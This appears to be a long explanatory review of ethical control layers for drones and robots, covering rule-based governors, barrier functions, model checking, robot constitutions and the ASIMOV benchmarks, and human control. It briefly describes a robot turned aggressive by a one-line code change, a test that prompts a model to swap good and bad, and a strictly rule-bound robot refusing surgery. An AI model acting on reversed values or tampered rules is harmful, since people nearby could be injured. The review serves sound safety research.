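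The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission orders, and the governor blocks any attack that matches one. If none matches, at least one obligation must also apply, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. An attack that passes both checks must also be proportionate. The governor searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least damage, and blocks the attack if even that damage is more than a table allows for a target of that importance.

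Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the controller proposed attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and reported which rule had applied. In the other, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. A prohibition protected the hospital regardless of the target's value, but the people in the taxi counted only towards the total damage, so the rule-based design still weighed some lives against military gain.

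Two scenarios show that the program follows its rules, but in both the drone had already identified its target with confidence, which is the hard part. Arkin and colleagues state as a major assumption that machines will be able to do this accurately in the confusion of battle. If a drone mistook a group of farmers in an open field for soldiers, none of the prohibitions about landmarks or hospitals would apply, and the governor could approve the attack. Arkin told Hyman, a technology writer, that he had received little or no feedback from the US Department of Defense and didn't know whether it would use the design.

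### Simulating the next move

The governor needs a rule for every kind of harm its designers want to prevent. A layer that predicts the outcome of each action needs fewer rules, because one rule against injuring people covers every way of injuring them.

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built such a layer for e-pucks, small mobile robots. The robot simulates each move it could make next in real time, along with the likely movements of anyone nearby. It then compares the predicted outcomes, including harm to others, and carries out the best move. A second robot stood in for a person in danger, and the first sometimes risked its own safety to protect it.

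The researchers then made the experiment harder by adding a second stand-in for a person. According to Elektor Magazine, both were heading for a hole, and the robot sometimes saved one and sometimes the other. Its rules didn't rank one person above the other, so small differences in position or timing may have determined which one it saved. A robot that recalculates several times a second could also switch between rescues and complete neither.

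*An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes a more general version, an "Ethical Layer" added on top of an existing controller to check predicted outcomes against a fixed set of rules. In four experiments, a humanoid robot followed a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and protected a second humanoid, which again stood in for a person. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other effort that had put moral principles into a robot, and described most work in the field as theory or simulation.

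In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield says he chose to judge actions by their consequences partly because a simulation can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. In *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) claims only that even a minimally ethical robot could be useful, not that the robot is ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

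Someone who wants to cause harm can also use predictions of it. In a related experiment, a robot predicted which button a player was about to press and waved its arms if that button was wrong. Changing one line of code made the robot competitive, and another change to that line made it aggressive. Arkin and colleagues anticipated this kind of tampering, so their design requires two-key permission to alter the rules that encode the laws of war. A layer that scores outcomes needs at least as much protection for its scoring.

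### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A control barrier function prevents a machine from crossing a boundary by limiting how fast it can approach. Suppose a drone must stay 5 metres from a person, and the software commands its speed directly. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the drone is far enough away and zero at the boundary:

h = distance − 5

They then limit how fast h can shrink:

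rate of change of h ≥ −0.5 × h

The engineers choose the rate, here 0.5 per second. At 9 metres h is 4, so the drone may approach at up to 2 metres a second. At 6 metres h is 1 and the limit is 0.5 metres a second, and at 5 metres the limit is zero. A drone that started at 9 metres and always flew at the limit would be about 6.5 metres away after two seconds and 5.5 metres after four, continually slowing and never reaching 5. With a rate of 2, it could approach at 8 metres a second from 9 metres and would have to slow down much more sharply.

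The layer changes the policy's command as little as it can. Suppose the person is 6 metres to the north, and the policy commands 3 metres a second north and 4 east. The layer cuts the northward speed to 0.5 and leaves the eastward speed alone, so the drone passes the person without stopping. If the policy's command already meets the limit, the layer does nothing. The limit applies at every moment, whereas a policy can meet an average safety limit while exceeding it on a third of its flights.

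The guarantee is proved mathematically for a simple drone, and applying it to a real one depends on several assumptions. The first is that the drone measures its distance from the person accurately. If its estimate can be wrong by a metre, a drone that stops at an estimated 5 metres may be only 4 metres away, so engineers have to set the boundary at 6 metres to keep it at least 5 away. No margin helps if the camera doesn't detect the person, because the software has no distance from which to calculate h.

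The calculation also assumed that the person stands still. If they walk towards the drone at 1.5 metres a second from 6 metres away, the gap must still shrink by no more than 0.5 metres a second, so the drone has to back away at at least 1 metre a second. It needs room behind it and an estimate of the person's speed.

Finally, no drone can change its speed instantly. At 45 metres, the rule allows an approach at 20 metres a second. A drone that brakes at 3 metres a second squared needs about 67 metres to stop from that speed, so it would reach the person before it stopped. Engineers can correct this by including the braking distance in h:

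h = distance − 5 − speed² / (2 × 3)

If a drone is flying straight at the person, keeping this h above zero limits its speed to about 15 metres a second when it is 45 metres away. A gust from behind would lengthen the braking distance further, so the calculation must include the strongest wind in which the drone will fly.

### Checking every case

Barrier functions suit rules about distance and speed. Choosing between landing sites depends more on logic, which engineers can check with a different kind of proof.

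Suppose the blood drone is losing height and has to come down at once. Its decision layer has three rules, in order of priority: do not endanger people, do not damage property, and do not lose the blood.

| Landing site | Most serious rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| River | Don't lose the blood |
| Car park | Don't damage property |
| Street | Don't endanger people |

The drone should never choose a site if it could reach another that breaks only a less serious rule. With four sites, there are 15 combinations in which it can reach at least one. A programmer might write the layer to look for solid ground first and consider the river only if there is none. This works correctly in most of the combinations. But if the drone can reach the river and the car park but not the field, it lands in the car park when it should choose the river, an error a tester could easily miss.

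A model checker is a program that tests whether a rule holds in every sequence of events that a model of the system allows. Engineers give it the model and the rule in a formal language. If the rule always holds, the result is a proof about the model. If the rule fails, the checker outputs a counterexample, which is the sequence that led to the failure. Here the counterexample would be the case with the river, the car park and no field, and the programmer could see at once what to fix.

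Dennis and colleagues (2016) applied model checking to a layer that selects plans by ranked ethical principles. According to *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023), they used a checker called Agent JPF to verify the decision policy in the program itself. Checking the program can catch mistakes that programmers make when they turn a correct design into code.

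The 2023 study instead checks a design. It models two disaster-response teams with three drones, their commanders and their planning software, and tests 31 formulas. The model has about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, but the checker finished in under ten seconds because it represents huge sets of states with compact formulas rather than visiting each state.

Some rules concern authority, such as one that bars a commander from taking manual control while a drone is avoiding a collision or its battery is too low. Other rules concern harm. The engineer gives each emergency action one consequence and a score, which is negative if the consequence is harmful. Under a "utilitarian" setting, the drone may take only the action with the highest score. Under a "do-no-harm" setting, it may take any action that scores zero or higher.

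The study also uses counterexamples as explanations. In one case, a drone is about to crash and can reach only its own team's hangar or a public car park. The design requires a commander's permission to use the hangar, and the checker found a sequence in which the commander refused. It displayed the sequence as a graph, which an engineer can follow to see that the refusal violated the formula. The engineer must then judge whether the fault lies in the drone's behaviour or in a formula that did not allow for a refusal.

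This is a good explanation for an engineer with time to read a graph, but the study acknowledges that end users would need answers in ordinary language. It leaves testing with users to future work. Proving that the drone follows a rule also doesn't make the rule fair. The checker confirms that the drone crashes into the car park if the commander refuses, which means the team can save its equipment by letting the drone hit strangers' cars.

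### Reasons from goals and beliefs

A layer that decides by checking named conditions can report which ones determined its choice. Many such layers follow the belief-desire-intention design. A belief is a statement the program currently treats as true, such as "the street is crowded". A desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the program has committed to. People explain their own actions in similar terms, so the layer's reasons need little translation to be readable. The explanation also accurately reflects the layer's decision, because the program tested the conditions it reports.

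*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how to generate these explanations. The program stores its goals as a tree, with the ways of achieving each goal below it. To explain an action, the method collects the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that made it possible, the conditions that ruled out alternatives, and any preference among the remaining options.

A full answer can be long. If an operator asks why the blood drone turned towards the river, it might give five reasons: it had a delivery to make, it was carrying blood, it had no new orders, the river was open and the street was crowded. If the operator asks why it chose the river rather than the street, the method removes the reasons that apply to both routes and leaves only the last two. In Winikoff's example of a robot fetching coffee, this cuts six reasons to two. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees,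 the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length once the full answer had more than ten reasons.

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people recruited online and analysed 104 responses. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than giving no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who got no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

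When people compared contrastive and full explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation, a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it did this "instead of charging the battery because I was not at the charging station". Few people would have wondered why the drone wasn't already charging, and the explanation left out the low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

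The machines behaved sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust was the right response, and the test can't show whether these explanations would help anyone notice a mistake. On a drone with a learned policy, the explanations would cover only part of the decision. If the policy proposes the street and the layer blocks it, the layer can report that the street was crowded, but not why the policy proposed it.

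### Ranking values before the journey

All of these layers need someone to decide which rules come first, and the right order may depend on the situation. Carmakers already define an operational design domain, which lists the conditions, such as road type and weather, in which a car can safely drive itself. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding values to it. The value-aligned operational design domain specifies which goals the car may sacrifice for which others, when that ranking applies, and who takes over when it no longer does.

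In their example, a car on a motorway may trade off emissions, travel time and the smooth flow of traffic, without ranking any above the others. It can enter this mode only if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car predicts with 85% confidence that the delay will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

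A handover takes time, so the car also has to estimate how late an answer would still be useful and prepare a fallback in case none arrives. Suppose the blood drone is flying at 15 metres a second and is 600 metres from the point where the routes divide, so it will get there in 40 seconds. If an operator needs 25 seconds to understand the problem and reply, the drone has to send its request within the next 15 seconds. It also needs somewhere safe to land before the routes divide in case nobody answers.

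AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a general-audience account of the same proposal, describes a car that encounters a dog on the road. The car has a fraction of a second to choose between swerving towards an oncoming car, hitting the roadside barrier and hitting the dog. No passenger could take over that quickly, so the designers have to set the priorities beforehand.

Rakow and colleagues suggest finding out whose values are at stake by simulating everyday encounters and showing the awkward ones to the people affected. For example, a car might overtake a cyclist at a legal distance and still frighten her. Cyclists who discuss the scene might say that splashing water or noise matters as well as distance, and designers could then make the car leave more room on wet roads. The same method could include residents under a drone's route, who can't change the drone's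 settings.

Rakow and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiment with it. They also leave open what it means in practice to respect a ranking. One suggestion is a target, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. A car could meet that target on empty roads, where the two rarely conflict, and ignore the environment wherever respecting it would slow the car down.

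### When every option breaks a rule

Arkin's governor always has a safe option, which is not to fire, but a drone in the air has no equivalent. Hovering drains the battery, and switching off the motors drops the drone on whatever is below. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models* counts even waiting for a lost radio link to return as risky once the wait is too long, and its utilitarian setting favors crashing the drone where it harms only itself.

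Strict rules can therefore leave a drone with no permitted action. The same study describes a drone seconds from running out of power above a football stadium. It can crash into the stadium or climb into the path of a small passenger aircraft. If both outcomes have negative scores, the do-no-harm rule forbids both, but the drone will still come down.

Barrier functions can conflict in the same way. Suppose a person walks towards a drone that has a wall behind it, and the drone must keep clear of both. If it may not climb either, there may be no speed that satisfies every limit. Engineers can let the software break a limit for a penalty, but this makes the rule one more term in a weighted trade-off. Or they can rank the limits and have the software break the least important first, as in a ranked decision layer. Here the drone would touch the wall to avoid the person. But a drone that hits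 a wall may fall on that person, so the layer also has to predict the consequences of breaking each rule, as Winfield's robot does.

The most practical response is to prevent such situations. Rakow and colleagues suggest searching for conflicts during design and removing them by changing what the machine can detect, what it can do or how strictly it pursues its goals. The blood drone's dilemma began when its battery was weaker than planned. Requiring enough tested charge for the longer route, plus a reserve, before takeoff would prevent most such dilemmas. Some would remain because batteries can fail in flight, and for those a ranking is better than leaving the choice to the learned policy.

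### One camera for both programs

A perception error shared by the policy and the layer is harder to find than a conflict between rules. If both use the old map, which doesn't show the festival, the policy proposes the river route and the layer approves it. The proof still holds, because the layer applied its rules correctly to what the map showed. The explanation is also accurate, because the program did treat the river bank as empty.

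Engineers can give the layer its own sensor. Suppose the drone's main camera misses one person in 100, and a heat camera used only by the layer also misses one in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both cameras miss the same person one time in 10,000. But if half of each camera's misses have a shared cause, such as a tree that hides the person from both, they miss the same person about one time in 200. The second camera then only halves the risk, and an engineer who assumed unrelated misses would underestimate that risk by a factor of 50.

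Another reply is to make the layer cautious when its information is uncertain. Arkin's governor allows an attack only if the target is identified with certainty above a threshold, and Rakow and colleagues attach a confidence level to each condition in their domains. Both help with blurred images and weak signals, but neither catches a mistake made with high confidence, such as one caused by an outdated map that looks complete. A layer that blocks every route it can't confirm as empty will also often keep the patient waiting for no reason.

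A separate layer keeps its main advantage despite these limits. A policy without one can fly over a crowd it has detected if the reward is high enough, whereas a drone with the layer does so only if the software fails to detect the crowd or has no rule about crowds. Engineers can measure how often detection fails, but missing rules are harder to count because nobody can list every situation in advance. This is one reason some researchers want a language model to apply general principles to cases that no rule mentions.

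## Can a foundation model judge whether a robot's action is acceptable?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on huge amounts of text and often images. Its training data covers festivals, hospitals and falling objects, so it may classify a drone flight over a festival as unacceptable even if no engineer wrote a rule about festivals.

A robot constitution is a set of principles, written in ordinary language, that a foundation model applies when it judges or chooses a robot's actions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists in 2009 said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's laws into robots because the laws are in English. Engineers can now give a robot a rule in English but can't be sure that the robot will follow it.

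### From a sentence to a refusal

Constitutional AI, a 2022 technique developed for chatbots, has a language model criticise and revise its own answers using a list of principles, called a constitution. AutoRT, a 2024 system for directing many robots, adapted this technique. According to Sermanet and colleagues, its constitution had rules about safety and the robot's own body, and the language model controlling the robot used them to criticise its own output. People wrote these rules by hand, so the rules could cover only a few of the rare situations that become dangerous.

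Engineers put the full text of a constitution at the start of the model's prompt. They add the camera image, a description of the robot's job and the proposed action, then ask whether the action violates the constitution. The model returns true or false, a reason, a corrected action and the number of the rule it applied. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified this as a violation, cited a rule about hazards and proposed turning off the stove first.

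The blood drone's constitution might include the rule "do not fly over a gathering if another route is open". Suppose the drone proposes a river route while its camera shows tents and people on the bank. The model might return "violation", cite the rule and suggest asking the operator. An ordinary program then has to read the verdict and release the plan, block it or send the correction back to the planner, because the model's text can't stop the drone by itself. Sermanet and colleagues propose a protected "safety brain" that would do this for every command, but they built only the checking step.

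### Chainsaws and hospital records

To test a model's judgement, Sermanet and colleagues needed dangerous scenes that they couldn't safely stage. They started with ordinary video frames of homes and offices. They used Gemini to suggest a change that would make each frame risky, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator to make it. They then used Gemini to generate several jobs for the robot, with harmless, helpful and harmful instructions for each job. The job matters because picking up a chainsaw may be reasonable for a demolition robot but isn't for a butler clearing a dining table.

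Other questions came from US hospital records, which Gemini rewrote from the injured person's point of view. In one, a man slices carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget the guard. The benchmark, ASIMOV, also includes ethical dilemmas.

ASIMOV has nearly three million instructions, but people voted on whether they were undesirable for only 1,140 of them. A model's alignment rate is the share of its verdicts that match the labels from these votes.

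Many of the picture questions can be answered without the picture, since swinging a chainsaw around is unacceptable in almost any room. The researchers therefore collected 59 more scenes by hand in which the answer depends on the image. For example, "Place finger under this" is acceptable for some objects but not for others. However, none of the 1,140 human labels are for these scenes, so the main results are weak evidence that a model can judge what a camera shows.

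### Generating rules and amending them

For each risky scene, Gemini also wrote rules to prevent the harm, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The researchers turned these rules into constitutions by picking some at random, having a model summarise them, or merging them one at a time and rejecting any that overlapped or conflicted with earlier ones.

They then used a language model to amend the rules automatically. The model generates a case in which a rule fails, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more failures. For instance, Asimov's First Law forbids injuring a human being, so a robot that followed it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law refers to minimising harm instead.

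The researchers also tested how much the verdicts depended on the written rules. In a second condition, they instructed the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey any constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
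| Three Laws, amended 10 times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended 5 times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended 10 times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline 84.3% is the average of the two conditions. In the normal condition, the same constitution raised alignment by only about four points, from 83.6% to 87.7%. Part of that gain may come from a difference in the question, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is more ambiguous than whether it breaks a rule. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions and reported the one with the highest average, so some of its lead is probably luck.

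Amending improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. Detailed rules mattered most when the researchers swapped good and bad. In the normal condition, the three words "do no harm" scored 86.3%, almost as high as the 128 rules, so the model's performance seems to come mostly from its existing judgement.

An alignment rate of 88% would also cause many false alarms in flight, where unacceptable actions are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 proposed actions is unacceptable, and the model judges both acceptable and unacceptable actions correctly 88% of the time. Out of those 1,000 actions, it would block about 120 acceptable ones and have an 88% chance of blocking the unacceptable one.

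### Decisions from science fiction

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) draws its test decisions from films, television series, novels and science books. A language model listed 824 of these works, recalled moments when a machine made an important choice, and wrote alternatives to that choice. People then marked the actions they would accept, and their answers counted only if they reached consensus. The labelled set has 264 answers to 51 questions.

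The fictional machines' decisions matched the human labels 21.2% of the time. The model matched them 79.4% of the time by itself and 95.8% with a constitution. The comparison with fiction means little, since many of these stories depend on a machine going wrong. The gain from the constitution is more interesting, but it amounts to about 43 answers, some of them to easy questions such as whether to launch a nuclear strike. The paper gives two sets of figures for the gain when good and bad are swapped, from 23.3% to 92.3% and from 51.3% to 91.9%.

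The merging process shows why people should review the rules. To assemble a constitution of 128 rules, the software rejected 1,446 candidates because they overlapped with others. It rejected a further 579, more than a quarter of all the rules it considered, because another language model found ethical problems in them. Stories about conflict also produce rules about it, such as one that allows violence against humans in immediate self-defence.

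### Newer benchmarks and newer models

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced ASIMOV with a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. Five people labelled each written scenario and video. The researchers removed cases where the labellers disagreed too much, and tested the leading models of September 2025 on three kinds of question.

Models did best on written descriptions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of scenarios on average. The best score fell to 74% when models had to predict how a proposed action would change the risk, which matters most when judging a robot's action. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 recognised risks much less accurately in video than in text, with gaps of 40% and 27% respectively.

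Models did worst when they had to apply the robot's physical limits to an image. In one question, a robot may lift 10 kilograms with each arm, and the model has to point to the objects the robot can safely lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers included a forbidden object. Every model did better with more computation before answering. Jindal and colleagues then trained models to reason about the limits first, and these models beat all the others on this kind of task.

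Newer models score much higher on Google's own tests. In July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and passes the movements to a vision-language-action model. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article for a company that sells customer-service software, lists these scores from Google's charts:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
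|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The previous robotics model, only a few months older, followed safety instructions less than half the time, while general-purpose models did so more than 90% of the time. Training a model for robots evidently doesn't make it safe around people. These percentages can't be compared with the 2025 alignment rates because the tests are different.

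With ER 2, Google introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests what a model does as well as how it classifies a scene. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that exceed the robot's limits, stopping the robot in an emergency, not giving the movement model tasks it probably can't do, and asking a person when an instruction or scene is unclear. Utomo notes that Google's launch post gives no scores for the benchmark and leaves them to a separate technical report.

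### The right verdict and the wrong movement

A robot can still cause harm after its model has judged the scene correctly. *LEASH* (2026), which tests a method for making robots follow a written safety policy, comes closest to showing this. In simulation, GPT-6 Luna planned paths that carried a drink around a laptop or keyboard rather than over it, which suggests that it took the risk into account. But it also knocked over objects and collided with people.

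Even with the safety method, the harm rate was 12.7% for Luna in simulation and 38.5% for Grok 4.7 on a physical robot. *LEASH* attributes part of this harm to unstable motion rather than unsafe decisions, though both models also often failed to follow instructions.

Stronger models did better. The method lowered GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation from 11.2% to zero, and Astra and three other models caused no observed harm in 13 runs each on the physical robot. With only 13 runs per model, though, any one model's true rate could still be about one harmful run in five.

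Google's tests of ER 2 show a similar drop in performance when a plan is turned into movement. Utomo reports that ER 2 scored 74% when it directed a person operating a robot remotely, but 60% when it directed a vision-language-action model on a real robot. The tests measured how well ER 2 directed tasks, not safety, but they suggest that a person can make up for an unclear instruction better than a vision-language-action model can.

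When the judge rejects a plan, ordinary software should block it rather than pass the rejection to the movement model as another instruction. A movement model may ignore the word "not", as one did in the experiments by Grant and colleagues. If the blood drone's movement model had the same weakness, the instruction "do not fly over the festival" could send the drone over the festival.

Engineers can also check the movement directly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SAFE-SMART, a method that translates written safety requirements into formal conditions and checks the robot's recorded path against them. On the blood flight, one condition might be that the drone never comes within 30 metres of a person. A path that breaks this condition fails the check, even if the model's verdict was sensible.

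Stopping is also not always the right response. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that accept-or-refuse judgements can't fully show how a robot responds to danger, and tests whether the robot should recover by itself or hand over to a person. That choice matters when a drone's model rejects every route, because the drone can't hover for long.

### What the drone does while it waits

Large models take time to answer, and a drone keeps moving in the meantime. At 15 metres a second, it travels 30 metres during a two-second delay. Longer constitutions increase the delay. The one that scored 84.3% has about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and Sermanet and colleagues warn that including it in full slows the model down. They point to a shorter one with 32 rules and 12,545 characters, which averaged 82.3%.

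A smaller model on the drone would answer faster and wouldn't need a radio link, but small models often make worse judgments. In the tests by Jindal and colleagues, GPT-5's two smaller versions were 5% and 20% less accurate than the full model at identifying the likely injury.

Hansen and Xu (2026) reply in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that their model can reason about the next step while the robot carries out the current one, and that it finds key moments in a video four times as fast as much larger models. But its estimates of when those moments occur are off by 0.96 seconds on average, or about 14 metres of flight. Utomo also reports that the model's live connection accepts only one image per second. That rate could be enough to review a choice of route 40 seconds ahead, but not to avoid a crane.

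A narrower program is better suited to sudden dangers. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a monitor that compares the movements of a robot and nearby objects with those expected for the task, and raises an alarm in under 100 milliseconds. In that time, the drone would travel at most 1.5 metres. The monitor can't decide whether a festival matters more than a patient, but detecting sudden dangers doesn't require that decision.

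### Bananas, eggs and invisible crisps

General rules also depend on how the model interprets each word. In live video tests, the model that Sermanet and colleagues used correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and forbade them to cut a hand. But in another test it forbade cutting a banana because it classified the fruit as "fragile", and it protected an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. For the blood drone, a model might classify eight people at a bus stop as a gathering, or fail to classify a queue outside the hospital as one.

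Sermanet and colleagues accept that rules always have unclear edges, and regard the egg as a moral question rather than a mistake. They reply that people can read and edit a constitution before using it, which isn't true of a network's weights. This is an advantage only for short constitutions, because a person can't carefully review 300,000 characters of overlapping rules before every change.

Even with good rules, a model can make errors because it misreads an image. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes automated tests in which one model creates difficult tasks for a robot model and another grades the answers. When asked for a flavour of crisps that wasn't in the scene, the robot model pointed to a bag of another flavour. A drone could similarly identify an empty landing pad where there is none, and its constitution would then permit the landing. The developers say that such tests reveal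 these errors and also produce training data to reduce them.

Other people can also try to mislead the model, which is one reason to run the judge separately from the model that plans.

### Whose judgement counts?

A model that matches the labels perfectly has learned the judgements of the people who made them. Removing questions they disagreed on makes the benchmark more reliable, but it also removes many of the disputes a delivery drone would raise, such as how much noise a neighbourhood should put up with. Injury records have a similar limit because they leave out harms that don't physically injure anyone, such as the loss of privacy when a drone films someone's garden.

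Sermanet and colleagues recognise that preferences differ between cultures and workplaces. They thought that collecting labels from many regions and groups was too large a task for their study, and they expect each organisation to repeat the vote with its own target audience. A drone company might interpret "target audience" as its customers and leave out the residents under its flight routes.

### Did the rule decide?

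A rule that the model cites may not have caused its verdict. Without any constitution, the model's verdicts already matched the human labels 83.6% of the time, so it would probably have reached many of the same verdicts without the cited rule. Sermanet and colleagues value these citations because they tie each answer to the constitution, but the citations may also lead the operator to assume that the rule caused the verdict.

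Engineers can test whether a cited rule affected the verdict by deleting it and running the same scene again, just as they can test a vision-language-action model's written reasoning by changing the text. If the model still rejects the river, the rule was at best one of several sufficient reasons. The results with good and bad swapped are better evidence that the text can influence a verdict, because alignment was much higher there with a long constitution than with none. But those results apply to a model with reversed values, not to the ordinary model an operator would use.

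Sermanet and colleagues also argue that robots need a common set of principles even if a constitution doesn't improve their scores, because different models have learned different things. This is a good argument for publishing the rules a drone is supposed to follow, but it doesn't show that the drone follows them.

### Limits that the developers set

Google claims less for its models than readers might infer from their scores. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes combining AI safeguards with traditional physical safety measures, and says that ER 2 can safely stop a robot when someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that its feature for stopping near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Sermanet and colleagues likewise intend their constitutions for research, not for machines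 that need safety guarantees.

The blood-delivery flight falls outside the model's permitted uses. Google DeepMind's official description of the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), says not to use it for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation.

A better benchmark score wouldn't determine where a particular drone may fly either. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because the benchmark tests the model but doesn't certify the whole machine or establish what that machine may do at a given site. A city would still have to decide whether drones may cross the festival. The drone's model could then check the camera images for tents and, if the result was uncertain, request the operator's input before the routes divide.

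## Which moral decisions should stay with a person?

A drone that asks its operator which route to take before the routes split leaves that moral decision with a person. A drone delivering blood can't ask about every moral decision, because even how high it flies over a garden affects someone's privacy. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which choices the drone may make alone. People disagree most about armed drones, which kill people even when they work as intended.

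### Enough control to answer for the result

Meaningful human control means that people understand a machine well enough, and have enough authority over it, to answer for what it does. The phrase comes from debates about weapons, but *Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022) applies it to military drones that carry only cameras and other sensors. Under the paper's two conditions, the operator must have information about the current situation and what is likely to happen next, and must be free to interpret the machine's output and act on their own judgement.

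If the operator of the blood flight can't see the crowd on the river bank, or can see it but can't change the route, it would be unfair to blame them alone for a crash.

Meaningful human control means neither steering a machine's every movement nor approving whatever it proposes. Automatic approval is hard to prevent because fuller explanations have mostly helped people accept good advice rather than reject bad advice.

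Steen and colleagues follow the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman in treating automation and human control as two separate scales, so more automation doesn't have to mean less control. For example, a drone can plan its own route and return to base when its radio fails, while soldiers decide what counts as a target.

### Four theories and one surveillance drone

Steen and colleagues imagined two soldiers on a United Nations peace mission. Their drone searches an area for buildings, objects and people, and the soldiers classify what it finds. The drone has no weapons, but headquarters may order an attack on someone the soldiers have labelled an enemy. The researchers sketched how the drone and the soldiers' display might work under each of four ethical theories.

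Utilitarianism judges a choice by its consequences. In the researchers' example, the drone picks its height by adding weighted scores:

| | Weight | Fly high | Fly low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of own troops | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Goodwill of local people | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Safe return of the drone | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 12 | 5 |

Flying high scores at least as well as flying low on every row, so any positive weights would give the same answer. The choice becomes a moral one if the rows conflict. If flying low raised the troops' safety score from 2 to 4, its total would be 15, and the drone would fly low, frightening a village to protect the soldiers. Although this is still only a choice of height, a commander might well want to make it personally.

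For decisions about people and buildings, the utilitarian display shows expected benefits as green bars and expected harms as red bars. Soldiers can extend the calculation from one hour and one kilometre to two days and 100 kilometres, though the wider estimates are less certain.

Deontology judges a choice by duties and rights. Here the drone obeys fixed rules, such as staying out of a certain area. The display lists duties that may apply, such as protecting civilians under the Fourth Geneva Convention, and offers a link to a commander. The soldiers still have to judge which duties apply and what to do when duties conflict.

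Relational ethics looks at how people depend on one another. If the drone finds a hospital, the display might show the manager's name and face, along with a note that the hospital also distributes food and water. This could fill a gap in the bars, which might include the patients but not the families who collect water there. The information could also be wrong, and Steen and colleagues acknowledge that fighters may pose as civilians.

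Under virtue ethics, the right choice is the one a person of good character would make. The display suggests virtues that suit the situation, such as humility about what one doesn't know, and may show an example of someone who acted well. It is meant to train soldiers' judgement over many missions, so it probably helps least with an urgent decision.

Steen and colleagues think the four approaches can be used together, and in all four they leave morally important decisions to people. But these displays are thought experiments, and a soldier under fire might not have time to read even one.

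### A robot that chooses what to hand over

The soldiers know in advance that their job is to classify people, but nobody knows which moral decisions will come up in a burning building. Students at Delft University of Technology therefore tested a robot that sorts decisions as they arise.

In *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), 40 people supervised a simulated firefighting robot. The robot faced choices such as whether to send a firefighter in for a victim or whether to evacuate people before putting out the fire. For each choice, it calculated a "moral sensitivity" score from facts such as the temperature and the number of victims. If the score was above a threshold, the robot asked the person to decide. Otherwise it announced that it would decide by itself, but the person could still take over.

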